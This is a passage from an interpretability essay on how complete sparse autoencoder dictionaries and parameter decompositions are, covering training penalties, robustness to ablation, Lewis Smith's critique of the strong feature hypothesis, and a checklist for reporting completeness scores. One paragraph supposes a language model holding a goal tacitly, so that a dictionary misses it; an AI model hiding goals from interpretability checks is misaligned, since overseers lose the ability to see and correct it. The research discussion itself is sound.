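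$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{l}-\mathbf{g}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{l}+\mathbf{g})$$

These add up to $\mathbf{b}$, so the weights are unchanged. The two readings are 1 and 0 on letters, where the activation is $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{l}$, and 0 and 1 on digits. Removing the unnecessary subcomponent therefore changes nothing, as long as base64 always comes with either letters or digits and those two directions never appear without base64. The flat count suggests that such splits are rare in practice, or at least that they don't increase with the available size.

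One of the training penalties favours this split. Bushnaq and colleagues penalise subcomponents that are often necessary, in order to separate unrelated mechanisms that share one subcomponent. For a subcomponent that is necessary on 500 tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to 500 × log₂ 501, or 4,484. Splitting it into two subcomponents that are each necessary on 250 tokens lowers the total by 11%, to 3,986. The researcher sets the weight of this penalty, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that a low weight tends to produce fewer subcomponents and to mix unrelated roles within them.

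Other choices also affect the units. A mechanism may need several subcomponents, so a separate clustering step groups them into full components. One setting in that step trades the number of components against their complexity, and Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune it carefully. The number of subcomponents in use depends on how use is defined. The main decomposition had 9,972, counting those with an average importance above one in a million. The test of different sizes instead counted those active at least once per million tokens.

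Another choice is how robust the model's predictions must be to removing subcomponents marked as unnecessary. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 when the optimiser had 20 steps to find damaging removals, 3.8 with 80 steps and 40 with 320. Some of these subcomponents can therefore matter a great deal in combination. Requiring full robustness may be too strict, since the optimiser could exploit small amounts of interference that have little effect in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues don't have a satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

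The decomposition accounts for all the weights by construction, because $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ contains the remainder. Running the model with only the subcomponents marked as necessary gives a more informative score. This raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The subcomponents marked as necessary on a given token therefore don't yet fully explain the model's behaviour.

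Parameter decomposition also counts parts of a computation, which may not correspond to concepts. In the second attention layer, one subcomponent responds to the word "it" and another to words such as "there" and "it" that often come before forms of "to be". Their roles mostly overlap. The broader subcomponent still responds to "it", which it would not do if absorption had occurred. But it isn't clear whether they should count as two concepts, one concept, or two steps in recognising a phrase.

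The method therefore mostly removes the dependence on available size, but researchers still have to choose the granularity. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a future version with adjustable detail, from short descriptions with only the most important subcomponents to long ones that match the model's full performance.

### Whether features are the right unit

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that networks represent some things as directions, and the strong version is that every mechanism in a network can usefully be explained in terms of such directions. Smith thinks the evidence supports the weak version but doesn't establish the strong one, because finding many linear features in a network doesn't show that it contains nothing else.

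One alternative is tacit representation, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program can rank moves with an explicit rule or by searching through possible continuations. The search may favour the same moves as the rule even though no part of the program contains the rule. If a language model represented a goal tacitly, a dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still have no latent for the goal. Its completeness score would accurately measure what the activations represent explicitly, but would give little evidence about whether the model had the goal.

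Smith also argues that saying a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it leads to a regress, because we would then have to explain how the feature understands the concept. He thinks researchers should start from what a representation does in the network, since its function gives it its meaning. This objection applies more to a labelled list of concepts than to a theory of directions. Smith remains sceptical of a version of the theory that has atomic directions but assumes nothing about their meaning, though he considers it more defensible.

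In comments on *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith noted that the strong version predicts a set of true features that a large enough SAE should converge on, and said he knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Song and colleagues' later simulation and Peng and colleagues' persistent latents weaken that objection, but they don't affect the argument about tacit goals. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title and that SAEs are more useful for exploring a model than for searching for its true variables.

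In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), Hilary Putnam imagines a world with three individuals and asks how many objects it contains. The usual answer is three, but a logician who counts every sum of individuals as an object gets seven: three individuals, three pairs and the whole. Putnam concluded that the question has no answer until someone decides what counts as an object. Realists such as Theodore Sider reply that some ways of dividing the world are privileged because they match its structure, and the theory of atomic features is a similar claim about networks. In the same way, "large", "blue" and "square" are three concepts, or seven if their combinations count. Whichever side is right, anyone reporting a completeness score has to state how they counted concepts.

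### What a completeness claim must state

Suppose a researcher reports that a dictionary "captures 98% of layer 8 of GPT-2 Small". Nobody can check this without knowing what the 98% measures. Leask and colleagues' largest dictionary supports a more precise claim: with 98,304 latents and an L0 of 43.9, it recovers 98.0% of the loss relative to zero ablation and 97.0% relative to mean ablation. A completeness claim should state:

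- **The score and its baseline.** Loss recovered should come with the original loss and the loss with the dictionary in place. As Bushnaq points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, an increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Giving the share of the original training that would reach the same loss makes the damage easier to judge. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for GPT-4 with one layer replaced by a 16-million-latent SAE.
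- **The reference list.** If the score counts concepts, readers need the full list, the reason for choosing it, and the number of general and specific concepts on it. They also need to know whether the researcher wrote the list before seeing the dictionary's latents. If there is no list, the claim should be about activity or predictions instead of concepts.
- **The dictionary size.** This should include both the total number of latents and the number that are live, with the rule for counting a latent as live. The type of SAE and the amount of training data belong here too.
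- **The L0.** The average should be for the text used in the test, because it can differ from the average on the training text.
- **The seeds.** Readers need the number of independent runs, the range of scores, and the share of latents that recur under a stated matching rule. If the score is stable but the latents aren't, the claim applies to the reconstruction and not to a particular list of concepts.
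- **The latents allowed per concept.** A researcher should give the score with one latent per concept and with a fixed larger number, along with the rule for combining them. A probe on the raw activations shows how much of any shortfall is due to the dictionary.
- **The curve across sizes.** A power law with a floor has three unknown constants, so at least four sizes are needed to test its fit. Since changing L0 can mimic the effect of changing size, the researcher should plot one curve with L0 held constant and another with the best L0 for each size, chosen by a rule set in advance. If the score is still rising at the largest size, the claim should give the score at that size and not extrapolate to 100%.
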